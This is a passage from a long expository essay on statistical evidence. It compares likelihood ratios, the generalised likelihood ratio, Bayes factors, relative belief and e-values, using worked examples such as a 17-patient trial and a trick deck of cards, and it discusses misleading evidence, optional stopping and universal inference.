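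"Objective" Bayesians try to solve this by choosing the weights with a formal rule that depends only on the problem. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald say in *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) that likelihoodists who are willing to average tend to prefer such weights. But more than one rule is possible. One puts even weights on the success rate, which seems to favour no rate over another. Another puts even weights on the chance that two patients both recover, which is the square of the rate. The Bayes factor for "above 0.2" against "0.2 or less" is 274 under the first rule and 135 under the second. Both figures are strong evidence, so the choice would hardly matter here, but it could with less decisive data.

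A better Bayesian reply is that different weights make different hypotheses. "The rate is somewhere between 0.8 and 1" is a much bolder claim than "the rate could be anything above 0.2", so the same 9 recoveries can count against the first and for the second without contradiction. The investigators had hoped for a rate of at least 0.8, so they would want to know that this claim did worse than "no improvement". Likelihoodists accept the mathematics behind this reply. Zhang, citing Royall and Blume, describes a prior as turning composite hypotheses into simple ones "by modifying the probability model".

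The disagreement is about whether the modified hypothesis is still the one the scientist asked about. A regulator who asks whether the rate is above 0.2 has not said how probable rates of 0.3 and 0.9 are, given that it is above 0.2. The Bayesian has to add those probabilities, and so answers a more specific question.

Evans (2016), in *Measuring statistical evidence using relative belief*, replies that the model is a matter of judgement too. The trial data don't require the assumption that all 17 patients had the same chance of recovery. Evans would have statisticians check the prior against the data, as they already check models, by asking whether the true value appears to lie where the prior gives little probability. This would expose a badly wrong prior, but it does much less to settle a disagreement between two reasonable priors, and people who share a model of a trial often disagree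 about the weights.

### A fair coin and a vaguer hypothesis

Suppose a coin lands heads in 5 of 10 tosses. If it is exactly fair, the probability of this result is 252/1024, or 0.246. If its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values weighted equally, the probability is 1/11, or 0.091. The Bayes factor is therefore 2.7 in favour of "exactly fair". But a fair coin's chance of heads is between 0 and 1, so the data appear to support a claim over one of its own consequences.

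Chugg et al. call a measure of evidence *coherent* if it never does this. The GLR is coherent and Bayes factors need not be, which Bickel counts as a reason to prefer the GLR.

The Bayesian can answer that the entailment disappears once the weights are part of the hypothesis. Uniform weights give zero probability to the chance of heads being exactly 0.5, so removing that value changes nothing, and the data also favour "exactly fair" over "some other chance of heads" by 2.7. Those two claims are incompatible, and Hawthorne's general law applies only to incompatible hypotheses.

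This answer does not cover every case. Lavine and Schervish, in *Bayes Factors*, showed that Bayes factors share a logical flaw that Schervish had earlier found in p-values used as measures of support. Royall's urn provides an example. Suppose the proportion of white balls is one-quarter, one-half or three-quarters, each equally probable beforehand, and five draws are all black. Comparing each claim with its negation gives:

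| Claim | Probability before | Probability after | Bayes factor against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-half | 33.3% | 11.6% | 3.8 |
| One-half or three-quarters | 66.7% | 12.0% | 15 |

The broader claim must still be more probable than the narrower one. But its probability started higher and fell further, so the evidence against it is stronger. A Bayes factor measures a change in belief, and logic doesn't require that change to favour the broader claim. Anyone who insists that evidence must support a broader claim at least as strongly as a narrower one that entails it therefore needs a different measure. I see no error in either measure, but calling both "evidence" is bound to cause confusion.

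Bayesians also regard the lower score of the vaguer hypothesis as a merit. If every chance of heads gets equal weight, "any chance of heads" gives each of the 11 possible counts in 10 flips a probability of 1/11. It therefore scores lower than the fair-coin hypothesis when the count is near 5, and higher when the count is far from 5. With 9 heads, the data favour it by a factor of 9.3. With 7 heads, the Bayes factor still favours fairness by a factor of 1.3, whereas the GLR favours "any chance of heads" by a factor of 2.3.

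Unlike the GLR, a Bayes factor can also support an exact value over its negation. For 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it favours a fair coin by a factor of 25. In the kidney cancer trial, the GLR favours unequal response rates for the two treatments by a factor of 1.45. The Bayes factor favours equal rates by a factor of 6.8, with weights spread evenly over the common rate under one hypothesis and over the two separate rates under the other.

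It is harder to say how large the penalty for vagueness should be. Evans notes that, for the mean of a normal distribution, spreading the prior more widely can make the evidence for any particular value as strong as one likes. Suppose an estimate is two standard errors from the null value, so that a 5% test just rejects the null. Under the alternative, let the weights follow a normal curve centred on the null value. If the curve's standard deviation is 10 standard errors, the Bayes factor favours the null by 1.4 to 1. At 100 standard errors the ratio is 14 to 1, and at 1,000 it is 135 to 1. People often choose a wide prior because they know little and want it to have little influence, but here its width determines the result. This conflict between tests and Bayes factors is the *Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*. It is a strong reason to base the weights on knowledge of which effects are plausible,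 where such knowledge exists.

### Combining results

Averaging makes it easier to combine data than maximising does. Suppose a coin lands heads and then tails, and we again compare a fair coin with an evenly weighted average over the possible chances of heads. Both hypotheses give heads on the first toss a probability of 1/2, so the Bayes factor is 1. That result shifts weight towards higher chances of heads, which lowers the average probability of tails on the second toss to 1/3. The second toss therefore favours the fair coin by a factor of 1.5. The product of the two Bayes factors is 1.5, which is also the Bayes factor for both tosses together.

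The product of the batches' Bayes factors is the same however one divides the data, provided the weights are updated between batches. The Bayesian Spectacles post *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part III* also calls this property coherence, though it is unrelated to entailment. If two laboratories each toss the coin once and each start from even weights, both will publish a Bayes factor of 1, and multiplying the two gives the wrong Bayes factor for the combined data. Published Bayes factors therefore cannot replace the likelihood function either.

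### Nuisance parameters

Averaging has a clearer advantage with nuisance parameters. Berger and Wolpert begin with nuisance quantities whose distribution is known. They recommend averaging over them and expect most non-Bayesians to agree.

*The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (Evans, 2024) gives an example in which maximising changes an estimate without any new data. Someone takes 10 measurements from a normal distribution with mean 0 and an unknown variance. The best estimate of the variance is the sum of their squares divided by 10. If the problem also includes 10 future measurements, maximising over them sets each one to 0, its most probable value. The estimate is then the same sum divided by 20, half what it was before. Averaging over the future measurements leaves the original likelihood function unchanged.

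Berger and Wolpert would still average if the distribution of the nuisance parameter were unknown, weighting its values by a prior conditional on the parameter of interest. They think even a non-Bayesian who accepts the likelihood principle should do this, with "noninformative" weights meant to represent a lack of prior knowledge. They consider maximising too crude to work in general.

Sometimes the likelihood splits into two factors, one for the parameter of interest and one for the nuisance parameter. Berger and Wolpert point out that ignoring the nuisance factor is strictly justified only if learning about one parameter would reveal nothing about the other, and whether that holds is a judgement about the prior. Statisticians ignore the nuisance factor when they fit a line to predict Y from Z and disregard how Z varies.

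The averaged function is an *integrated likelihood*. Berger, Liseo and Wolpert (1999), in *Integrated likelihood methods for eliminating nuisance parameters*, observed that statisticians tended to treat it as a by-product of Bayesian analysis, and argued for studying it as a method of its own, especially with default weights. This could suit a likelihoodist who is willing to average over nuisance parameters but not over the hypotheses of interest. Although someone still has to supply the weights, Evans adds that an integrated likelihood is a likelihood for a model that includes them, whereas a profile likelihood is often not a likelihood for any model of the data.

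The choice between the two methods often makes little difference in practice. Cousins and Wasserman (2024), in *PHYSTAT Informal Review*, report that the methods agree in large samples when the model is regular and has a fixed, finite number of parameters. In small samples, or when there are many nuisance parameters, they can give different results. Berger and Wolpert warn that either method discards information. Later studies that share the nuisance parameter need the whole likelihood function.

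### Why Berger and Wolpert use priors

Berger and Wolpert argue that using a prior is the only generally sensible way to apply the likelihood principle. They find methods based on likelihood alone completely convincing only in simple problems, such as testing two simple hypotheses, where these methods agree with some Bayesian analysis. Harder problems usually require comparing one range of parameter values with another, which takes some kind of average. Without a prior, this average depends on the scale used for the parameter, as the area under a likelihood curve does. A Bayesian who switches scales also converts the prior, so the answer stays the same.

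One of their examples, from Fraser, Monette and Ng, uses an unknown whole number θ greater than 1. The observation is, with equal probability, half of θ (rounded down), twice θ, or twice θ plus one. If the observation is 10, then θ must be 5, 20 or 21, and these have equal likelihoods because each gives the observation a probability of 1/3. But halving the observation and rounding down gives the true θ two-thirds of the time, while doubling it gives the true θ at most one-third of the time.

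Bayesians explain this by saying that equal likelihoods lead to equal confidence only if 5, 20 and 21 were equally probable beforehand. Such equality cannot hold for every possible observation, because probabilities spread over infinitely many numbers must eventually decline. With the standard default weights for this problem, proportional to 1/θ, the probability of 5 is about 0.67.

A pure likelihoodist can accept all of this and still hold that an observation of 10 is equally good evidence for each of the three numbers. Royall never claimed that evidence alone determines what to believe. So the example is a good argument against estimating θ from the likelihood function alone, but a weaker one against using likelihood ratios to measure evidence.

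Berger and Wolpert recommend *robust Bayesian analysis*, which uses every prior that seems plausible and treats the answer as clear only if all of them lead to essentially the same conclusion. In the 17-patient trial, suppose we consider only weightings of the rates above 0.2 that never give a higher rate more weight than a lower one. Every such weighting gives a Bayes factor between 1 and about 51 in favour of a rate above 0.2 over a rate of exactly 0.2. Anyone who thinks large improvements are no more probable than small ones can therefore tell which hypothesis the evidence favours, but not how strongly.

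Sometimes no plausible set of priors is available. Berger and Wolpert give the example of estimating the median of a completely unknown continuous distribution from 15 observations. The interval from the fourth-smallest observation to the fourth-largest contains the median in 96.5% of samples. They accept that a Bayesian might use this frequentist interval, because reasonable priors over all continuous distributions are hard to construct. They call such compromises "a forced stab in the dark" and maintain that the evidence is still in the likelihood function.

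### Relative belief

Evans has developed a variant that uses the probability of a hypothesis instead of its odds. Its measure of evidence, the *relative belief ratio*, is the probability after the data divided by the probability before. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the hypothesis, and one below 1 is evidence against it. The relative belief ratios of two exact parameter values are in the same proportion as their likelihoods. For one exact value of a continuous parameter, the ratio usually equals the Bayes factor, so it is again 2.7 for a fair coin after 5 heads in 10 tosses.

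For ranges of values, the relative belief ratio and the Bayes factor can differ greatly. In the 17-patient trial with even weights, the probability of a rate above 0.2 rises from 0.8 to 0.9991, a relative belief ratio of only 1.25. No result could have given a higher ratio, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The ratio for "0.2 or less" is 0.0046, and dividing the ratio for "above 0.2" by this gives the Bayes factor of 274.

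Evans measures the strength of evidence separately from the size of the ratio. In simple cases, the strength is how firmly one should now believe what the evidence indicates. Here that is 99.9%, so Evans does not read 1.25 as weak evidence. Evans also rejects universal scales for the ratio, including Royall's benchmarks, using an example in which someone picks one item at random from a million and reveals only that it is among a certain thousand. Each item in that thousand then has a relative belief ratio of 1,000 but only a 0.001 probability of being the one picked, and Evans calls this very weak evidence.

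A likelihoodist would say instead that the clue is strong evidence for that item over any item outside the thousand, but no evidence for it over the other 999. In Royall's diagnosis example, a positive result likewise has a likelihood ratio of 47.5 but leaves the probability of disease at 4.5%. Evans includes the final probability in the strength of evidence, and so recombines the questions of belief and evidence that Royall had separated.

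## How often the generalised likelihood ratio misleads

Royall's pairwise ratios, Zhang's GLR and the Bayes factor can all favour a false hypothesis, because chance sometimes produces unrepresentative data. A likelihood ratio that strongly favours a false hypothesis over a true one is *misleading evidence*. Frequentists want to know how often a method produces it. Pure likelihoodists reply that this frequency matters when planning a study but has no bearing on what the data show once they are collected. When both hypotheses are simple, misleading evidence is rare, so likelihoodists have little reason to worry about it. That rarity is no longer guaranteed when the likelihood is maximised over a composite hypothesis, as it is in the GLR.

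### The bound for two simple hypotheses

Suppose hypothesis A is true and hypothesis B is false, and write p_A(x) and p_B(x) for the probabilities they give to a result x. Let M be the set of results that favour B by a factor of at least k. Every result in M satisfies p_A(x) ≤ p_B(x)/k. Adding up these inequalities over M gives

P_A(M) ≤ P_B(M)/k ≤ 1/k,

since P_B(M) is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Misleading evidence of strength 8 therefore has a probability of at most 12.5%, and misleading evidence of strength 32 a probability of at most 3.1%.

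The bound also holds for an investigator who checks the ratio after every observation and stops as soon as it reaches k. M now contains every sequence of observations that ends when the ratio first reaches k. No sequence in M is the beginning of another, so their probabilities under B still add up to at most 1, and the same inequality follows. An investigator who seeks evidence of strength 8 for a false B therefore has at most a 1 in 8 chance of finding it, however long they continue.

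Royall's urn example shows that no general bound could be lower. Suppose half the balls in an urn are white and half are black, and someone draws with replacement, hoping to support the hypothesis that all of them are white. Three white balls in a row give a ratio of 8, but a black ball before that reduces the ratio to zero for good. The probability of ever reaching 8 is therefore exactly 1/8. In many problems, the probability of a misleading ratio this large is much lower. For two possible means of a normal distribution and a fixed number of observations, it is at most 2.1%.

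Evans reports the complaint that there is no reason to use an urn as the standard for evidence in general. The bound partly answers this complaint, because the same guarantee holds for the benchmark of 8 in every comparison of two simple hypotheses.

### Maximising over several parameters

The proof works only if the probabilities under B add up to at most 1. The GLR's numerator uses the member of the alternative that best fits the observed result, and this member may differ from one result to another. The maximised likelihoods of all possible results then add up to more than 1. In the 17-patient trial they add up to about 5.9.

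How much this matters depends mainly on how many parameters are free. If p unknown means are each measured once, with a normally distributed error of known standard deviation, the best-fitting value of each mean is its measurement. Twice the natural logarithm of the GLR for the best-fitting values against the true ones is then the sum of the p squared errors, with each error measured in standard deviations. This sum has a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, so the probability of a GLR of at least k against the truth is the probability that such a variable is at least 2 ln k.

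| Number of means | GLR of 8 or more against the truth | GLR of 32 or more against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Bound for simple hypotheses | 0.125 | 0.031 |

With one mean, the probability that the GLR reaches k against the truth is well below the bound of 1/k. With two, it equals the bound exactly, because a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom exceeds 2 ln k with probability 1/k. With ten, the GLR usually gives "strong evidence" against the truth. By Wilks' theorem, roughly the same probabilities hold for large samples from any regular model.

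The GLR is fairly safe for questions about a single parameter, like most of the clinical questions for which Zhang proposed it. In the 17-patient trial, if the success rate is exactly 0.2, the GLR for "some other rate" reaches 8 only when either no patients or at least eight patients recover, which happens in 3.3% of trials.

Bickel found that replacing an exact hypothesis with an interval also substantially reduces the probability of misleading evidence, even in small samples. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the probability of a GLR of at least 8 against "exactly 0.5" is about 4%, but against "between 0.45 and 0.55" it is less than one in a million.

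One could instead demand a higher ratio when more parameters are free. With ten free means, a GLR of about 2,000 or more against the true hypothesis has probability 1/8, the most that the bound allows for a ratio of 8 or more. But choosing 2,000 for this reason means setting a cutoff from the ratio's sampling distribution, as the GLRT does.

### Sampling until the ratio is high

With optional stopping, the GLR often misleads even when there is only one parameter. Mayo's *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018) gives figures for an investigator who samples from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a known standard deviation, and checks after every observation whether the sample mean is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. At that distance the GLR is 6.8. The probability of reaching it is 5% with one observation, 19% within 10, 37.5% within 100 and 53% within 1,000.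 When two simple hypotheses are compared, the probability of reaching a ratio of 6.8 in favour of the false one is at most 14.6%, however long the sampling continues.

An investigator who can sample without limit is certain to get a GLR above any given k eventually. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the sum of n independent standard normal variables rises to nearly √(2n ln ln n) infinitely often as n grows. Twice the logarithm of the GLR is the square of that sum divided by n, so each time it rises to nearly 2 ln ln n, and the GLR itself to nearly ln n. The wait can be very long, since ln n reaches 8 at about 3,000 observations and 32 only at about 8 × 10¹³.

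At a forum in 1959, the Bayesian Leonard Savage argued that plans for when to stop collecting data are irrelevant to the evidence. Peter Armitage, who worked on medical trials, answered that if someone deliberately stops once the data depart far from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that", and asked whether Bayesian methods did not have the same fault. Savage replied with the 1/k bound for two simple hypotheses. Mayo calls this a "sleight of hand" because Armitage's example had a composite alternative.

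Mayo is right about Savage's reply, but Savage could have given a better one. If the weights on the alternative add up to one and do not change with the data, averaging turns the alternative into a simple hypothesis. The bound then applies to the Bayes factor against an exact null under any stopping plan. Armitage had in mind equal weights over the whole number line, which cannot add up to one.

The comparison also shows why the GLR fails. With m simple rivals chosen in advance, the probability that at least one has a likelihood k or more times that of the true hypothesis is at most m/k, the sum of their separate bounds. Mayo makes a similar point against Savage, arguing that the guarantee weakens as the number of hypotheses grows, even if all of them are chosen before seeing the data.

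### The trick deck

Royall gives an extreme example of this. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck of cards, turns over the top one and finds the ace of diamonds. The probability of that card is 1/52 if the deck is normal and 1 if it is a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds. By the law of likelihood, the ace therefore favours the trick deck by a factor of 52. Any other card would have favoured a trick deck of 52 copies of that card by the same factor.

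Royall accepted that the card is strong evidence for a deck of aces of diamonds over a normal deck, but held that trick decks are so rare that one should still believe the deck is normal. The bound supports him, since a normal deck produces misleading evidence for that trick deck only once in 52 draws.

The composite hypothesis "this is a trick deck of 52 identical cards" always has a member that gives the observed card a probability of 1. A normal deck gives that card a probability of 1/52, so the GLR is 52 whichever card is drawn. If the deck is normal, the probability of misleading evidence is therefore 1. Averaging over the 52 possible trick decks with equal weights instead gives every card a probability of 1/52, the same as for a normal deck, so the ratio is 1.

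Suppose the probability that the deck is a trick deck is 1% before the draw, spread evenly over the 52 kinds. After the ace of diamonds appears, the probability of a deck of aces of diamonds rises from about 0.02% to 1%. The other 51 kinds are impossible, so the probability of "some trick deck" is still 1%. Royall's distinction between evidence and belief explains why a ratio of 52 for one kind of deck need not convince anybody. It does not justify a ratio of 52 for "some trick deck", which follows from the generalised law but not from Royall's strict view.

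Even a likelihoodist has a reason to distrust that figure. Suppose a report gives the GLR of 52 without naming the card. That report is certain under a normal deck and under every trick deck, so by the law of likelihood it is no evidence either way. The same reasoning applies to the ten means. The GLR exceeds 8 with probability 0.94 when the null is true, so learning only that it exceeded 8 cannot favour any rival by a factor of more than 1/0.94, or about 1.06. The full data may favour a rival much more strongly. But scientists often publish a single figure, and what readers can infer from it then depends on its sampling distribution, even if they don't care about long-run error rates.

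Mayo wants more than this. Her book quotes the statistician George Barnard's remark that there is always a rival hypothesis on which "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". She thinks an account of evidence that favours such rivals has failed, and rejects Royall's appeal to belief on three grounds:

- A scientist may arrive at the same hypothesis by stating it in advance or by searching the data for something that fits. The likelihood and the prior probability are the same in both cases, yet the evidence seems weaker after a search.
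- People find stories made up after the event convincing. Medical journals have defended papers whose authors changed the outcome they were measuring after seeing the results, so scientists' own sense of what is plausible is poor protection.
- The search does not make the hypothesis less believable. It makes the test less able to reveal that the hypothesis is false.

*Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* argues that error rates show whether somebody has tested a claim well in the present case, as well as how a method performs over many repetitions.

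A strict likelihoodist can answer part of this. If a trial measured 20 outcomes and reported only the best, the report leaves out data, and a reader who knew about all 20 would use a different likelihood function. This reply works when results are hidden, but not when someone openly searches a complete data set for the best-fitting hypothesis. Mayo and Royall disagree about whether such a search affects the evidence.

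Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'*, tries another defence, rejecting the usual analysis of an example that Birnbaum published in 1969 against the likelihood principle. In the discussion of Mayo's post, Lew argued that likelihoods are comparable only within one statistical model, and that "whatever happened had to happen" belongs to a different model from the hypotheses it is compared with. Gandenberger asked why the model could not be enlarged to include both. Lew answered that the enlarged model would have to give the data a definite probability for every parameter value. That is a fair requirement to impose on Barnard's vague rival, but the trick deck meets it, because a model with one normal deck and 52 trick decks is completely specified.

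Another draw resolves the trick-deck problem. If the person replaces the card, shuffles and draws again, a normal deck yields a different card 51 times in 52, which reduces the GLR for "some trick deck" to zero. With more data, the best-fitting member usually has to fit several observations at once, so its advantage becomes less misleading. In some problems, though, each new observation adds a new parameter.

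### One hundred pairs of measurements

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published the standard example in 1948. *The Neyman-Scott ‘Paradox’* (2016) describes a simple version, in which someone measures each of N quantities twice. The measurement errors are all normally distributed with the same variance, and the aim is to learn that variance. The quantities have different unknown means, which are nuisance parameters.

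The profile likelihood sets each mean to its best-fitting value, which is halfway between the two measurements. If they are 10.0 and 10.4, the fitted mean is 10.2, which is 0.2 from each. The true mean is almost certainly somewhere else, and the squared distances from it add up to more. On average, fitting the mean halves the sum of squares, so the best-fitting variance is about half the true one. Adding more pairs does not correct this, because each pair has its own mean to fit.

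Let S be the sum of the squared distances from the fitted means. The profile likelihood of a variance v is proportional to

v^(−N) × exp(−S/(2v)).

If the true variance is 1, the expected value of S is N. When S equals N, the profile likelihood of a variance of one half is 2^N × e^(−N/2) times that of the true value. For 100 pairs, this ratio is about 2 × 10⁸, which is typical, and it is at least 8 in about 99% of samples.

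Many likelihoodists would instead use the likelihood of v based only on the difference between the two measurements in each pair. The distribution of this difference does not depend on the pair's mean, and its variance is twice the error variance. The resulting likelihood is proportional to v^(−N/2) × exp(−S/(2v)). It peaks near the true variance, and in the same typical sample it is about 4.6 million times as high at the true variance as at half that value. Averaging the full likelihood over each pair's mean with equal weights gives the same function.

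The example supports Royall's preference for removing nuisance parameters exactly, as here, over using the profile likelihood. It also weakens the case for the generalised law, since agreement with the profile likelihood was the main reason for choosing the maximum over an average. The profile likelihood is reliable when there are few nuisance parameters relative to the data, but knowing whether there are few enough requires checking how it behaves over repeated samples.

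### When the larger model always fits at least as well

Scientists often compare *nested* models, in which the smaller is a special case of the larger. For example, every straight line is a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient of zero. The best-fitting parabola therefore fits at least as well as the best-fitting line, and with noisy data it nearly always fits better, even if the true relationship is a line.

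Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, compares the GLR in such cases to a thermometer whose mercury can rise but never fall. The GLR grows with each parameter one maximises over, and its value alone does not show how much of the growth is evidence and how much comes from the maximising. Vieland suggests looking for a measure that combines the maximum of the likelihood-ratio curve with the area under it. But that area depends on how one labels the parameter values.

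Malcolm Forster and Sober's remedy is to judge models by how well they would predict new data, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The example of the ten means shows why this requires a penalty. When p means are fitted to the existing data, the log-likelihood is higher than at the true means, by p/2 on average. But each fitted mean is slightly wrong, so for a new set of measurements the log-likelihood is lower at the fitted means than at the true ones, again by p/2 on average. The fit to the old data therefore overstates the fit to new data by p on average, so the AIC subtracts one from the maximised log-likelihood for each parameter.

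The AIC selects the larger model only if the GLR exceeds e^p, where p is the number of extra parameters. If the smaller model is true, it makes this error 16% of the time with one extra parameter and 3% of the time with ten. The error rate no longer grows with the number of parameters, but in large samples it does not fall as more data are collected.

Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019) object to this in *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*. They think a measure of evidence should favour the wrong model ever more rarely as the sample grows, whichever of the two models is wrong. The AIC does not meet this requirement, but criteria whose penalty grows suitably with the sample do. One is the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts half the logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter. When the larger model has one extra parameter, this criterion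 wrongly prefers it about 3% of the time with 100 observations and 0.2% of the time with 10,000.

Dennis and colleagues also consider what happens when neither model is true, as is usual in their field, ecology. They then define an error as choosing the model that is further from the process that produced the data. As the sample size grows, the error rates of their evidence measures still fall to zero, but a Neyman–Pearson test's probability of wrongly rejecting the null can rise, in some cases towards 1. Their position lies between Mayo's and Royall's, since they judge a measure of evidence by its error rates but do not use a fixed error rate to set the cutoff.

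Malcolm Forster argued in *Counterexamples to a Likelihood Theory of Evidence* (2006) that the likelihoods do not contain all the evidence. In one of his examples, a quantity X equals 4 in each of 20 trials. A second quantity, Y, equals X plus an error that is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, and is 3.5 in ten trials and 4.5 in the other ten. Hypothesis A, which is true, is that Y is X plus such an error. Hypothesis B is that X is Y plus such an error. The probability of the observed Y values given X under A is (1/2)²⁰, the same as the probability of the observed X values given Y under B. Yet B looks plainly false, because its errors should be independent of Y but are +0.5 whenever Y is 3.5 and −0.5 whenever Y is 4.5.

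Zhang and Zhang (neither is the Zhang of the generalised law) defend the likelihoodist in *Likelihood and Consilience*. They point out that A gives probabilities for Y and B gives probabilities for X, and that the law of likelihood compares only hypotheses about the same variables. Forster had also tried to make A and B comparable by adding to each the claim that its input values were certain to be what they were. The likelihoods are still equal, but B now contains a claim fitted to the data, as the hypothesis of a trick deck is, and B's advantage on that claim exactly cancels the strong evidence against its pattern of errors.

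Zhang and Zhang prefer to assume that all 20 trials follow one joint distribution, and to use the best-fitting input distribution for each hypothesis. The likelihoods are then (1/2)²⁰ for A and (1/2)⁴⁰ for B, so the ratio favours A, the true hypothesis, by about a million to one. This answers the example convincingly, but the ratio is a GLR because the input distributions were fitted to the data. In harder cases it would need some correction for how flexible each hypothesis is.

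### Testing on fresh data

The AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, hold back some of the data and find out. Their method restores the 1/k bound for composite hypotheses:

1. Split the observations into two groups.
2. Use the first group to choose one member of the alternative, for example the best-fitting one.
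3. On the second group alone, divide the likelihood of that member by the highest likelihood within the null.

Once the first group has determined the choice, the chosen member is a simple hypothesis as far as the second group is concerned. Call it B, and let A be the true member of the null. The expected value of the likelihood ratio of B to A, when A is true, is

Σ p_A(x) × p_B(x)/p_A(x) = Σ p_B(x) ≤ 1,

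where the sum runs over the results that A allows. The method divides by the highest likelihood within the null, which is at least as high as A's, and that can only lower the ratio. A non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 cannot reach k with a probability above 1/k, since those occasions alone would bring its average above 1. So the bound holds for every member of the null, at every sample size and without Wilks' conditions.

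In the trick-deck example, if we use the first card to choose which trick deck to consider, we cannot also use it to test that choice. If we replace the first card and draw again, the likelihood ratio of that trick deck to a normal deck is 52 if the second card matches the first and zero if it does not. If the deck is normal, the expected value of this ratio is exactly 1.

This guarantee reduces the test's power. Suppose 4 of the first 8 patients in Royall's trial recovered and 5 of the last 9. The estimated rate from the first group is 0.5, and the likelihood ratio of that rate to 0.2 on the second group is 14.9. Swapping the groups gives 5.7. Wasserman and colleagues also allow averaging the two ratios, which keeps the guarantee and here gives 10.3. A 5% test needs a ratio of 20, so the method would not reject the null, although the exact p-value is 0.0026. Ramdas and Manole, in *Randomized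 and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023), put the loss (in efficiency, for example) at a factor of about 2 to 4 in regular models without nuisance parameters.

The method is most useful where the ordinary GLRT has no reliable cutoff. One such problem is deciding whether a sample comes from one normal population or a mixture of two. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) notes that the guarantee does not establish whether the test has competitive power. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), Shi and Drton have proved that the test detects departures from the null at the best possible rate in large samples. The same survey mentions a test of whether the logarithm of a density is concave, for which no other valid test is known.

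*Universal inference for variance components* (2025) applies the method to variances that may be zero, where the null lies at the edge of the permitted range. It also uses Ramdas and Manole's improvement, which compares the ratio with 20 times a random number between 0 and 1 instead of with 20. The test still wrongly rejects the null at most 5% of the time and has more power. A frequentist may welcome this, but a likelihoodist will see that the verdict depends partly on a number unrelated to the subject under study.

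### E-values

The split likelihood ratio is an *e-value*, a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. The argument just given for the split ratio applies to all e-values, so the probability that an e-value reaches k is at most 1/k when the null is true. The GLR is generally not an e-value. In the trick-deck example, its expected value under the null is 52.

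One can think of an e-value as the payout on a one-pound bet against the null. If the null is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is a reason to doubt the null. In *Safe Testing* (2019), Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen emphasise that this makes it easy to combine studies. Someone who stakes the payout from one study on the next still cannot expect a profit under the null, even if they decide whether to run the next study after seeing the earlier results. The product of the e-values is therefore also an e-value, whereas GLRs do not combine by multiplication.

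Grünwald and colleagues proved that e-values exist for completely general testing problems, including those in which both hypotheses are composite. They judged e-values by how quickly they would grow the capital of a bettor who reinvests everything, so they maximised the expected logarithm of the e-value under the least favourable member of the alternative. The resulting e-values are Bayes factors whose weights make the averaged null and the averaged alternative as hard as possible to tell apart.

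Not every Bayes factor is an e-value. If we spread the weights evenly over the rates on each side of 0.2, the 17-patient trial gives a Bayes factor of 274 for "above 0.2". When the true rate is exactly 0.2, the expected value of this Bayes factor is nearly 10, because most of the null's weight is on rates at which many recoveries would be extremely improbable. If we instead put all the null's weight on 0.2, the Bayes factor is 33. This version is an e-value, because its expected value is 1 at a rate of 0.2 and lower at every rate below that.

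The alternative "above 0.2" is a problem because it includes rates arbitrarily close to the null. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) explains that no bet can be expected to grow at the point where the two hypotheses meet. The best worst-case e-value is therefore the constant 1, which amounts to not betting. To get a useful answer, the investigator must leave a gap between the hypotheses, and the attainable growth shrinks to zero as the gap closes.

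Suppose the investigators in Royall's trial say that only a recovery rate of 0.4 or more would be worth having. The optimal e-value for "0.4 or more" against "0.2 or less" is then the ordinary likelihood ratio of 0.4 to 0.2, which is about 51 for 9 recoveries. A strict likelihoodist would have recommended the same comparison to a regulator with that target, so strict likelihoodists and e-value theorists report the same number when there is a natural target.

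Bayesians have reservations about the more general claims. Bon and Robert (2024), in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, note that rejecting the null takes more extreme data with e-values than with p-values. They add that in a product of e-values from successive studies, only the first is a coherent Bayes factor, because the later ones need not use updated weights.

### What the guarantee costs a likelihoodist

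Grünwald and colleagues suggest that e-values may suit followers of Fisher, Neyman and Jeffreys alike. Their list leaves out pure likelihoodists, who might hesitate because the split ratio depends on the order of the results. Suppose the same 9 recoveries had come in a different order, with 6 among the first 8 patients and 3 among the last 9. Choosing a rate on the first group and testing it on the second would then give a ratio of 0.05 instead of 14.9. The likelihood function is the same for both orders, so by the likelihood principle they carry the same evidence. Anyone who reads the split ratio as the strength of the evidence therefore has to give up that principle.

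The e-value of 33 is easier for a likelihoodist to accept. It is the weighted average likelihood over the rates above 0.2, divided by the highest likelihood at or below 0.2. Wasserman and colleagues mention this construction as an alternative to splitting. It uses all the data and depends only on the likelihood function and the weights. For any true rate in the null, the e-value is no higher than the likelihood ratio of the averaged alternative to that rate, and both of these are simple hypotheses. Royall's bound therefore applies, even with unlimited optional stopping.

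But this method needs weights, which pure likelihoodists refuse to supply, and it treats the two hypotheses unequally. It compares the null's highest likelihood with the alternative's weighted average. Reversing these roles changes the ratio in favour of "above 0.2" from 33 to about 750. Frequentists are used to this asymmetry, since they protect the null from false rejection. A likelihoodist who only wants to measure how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over the other has no reason to treat the hypotheses differently. The GLR of 91 treats them alike and needs no weights, but it has no general guarantee against misleading evidence.

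Both constructions start from likelihoods, but the definition of an e-value refers only to expected values, so it can also apply to a model without a likelihood function.

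## Models with no likelihood function, and Berger and Wolpert's principle

The models for the bent coin and the 17-patient trial each have a likelihood function. People disagree about whether to plot, maximise or average that function, but they all start from it. Some models have no likelihood function, because no single function gives the probability or density of the data under every hypothesis.

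### Densities and null sets

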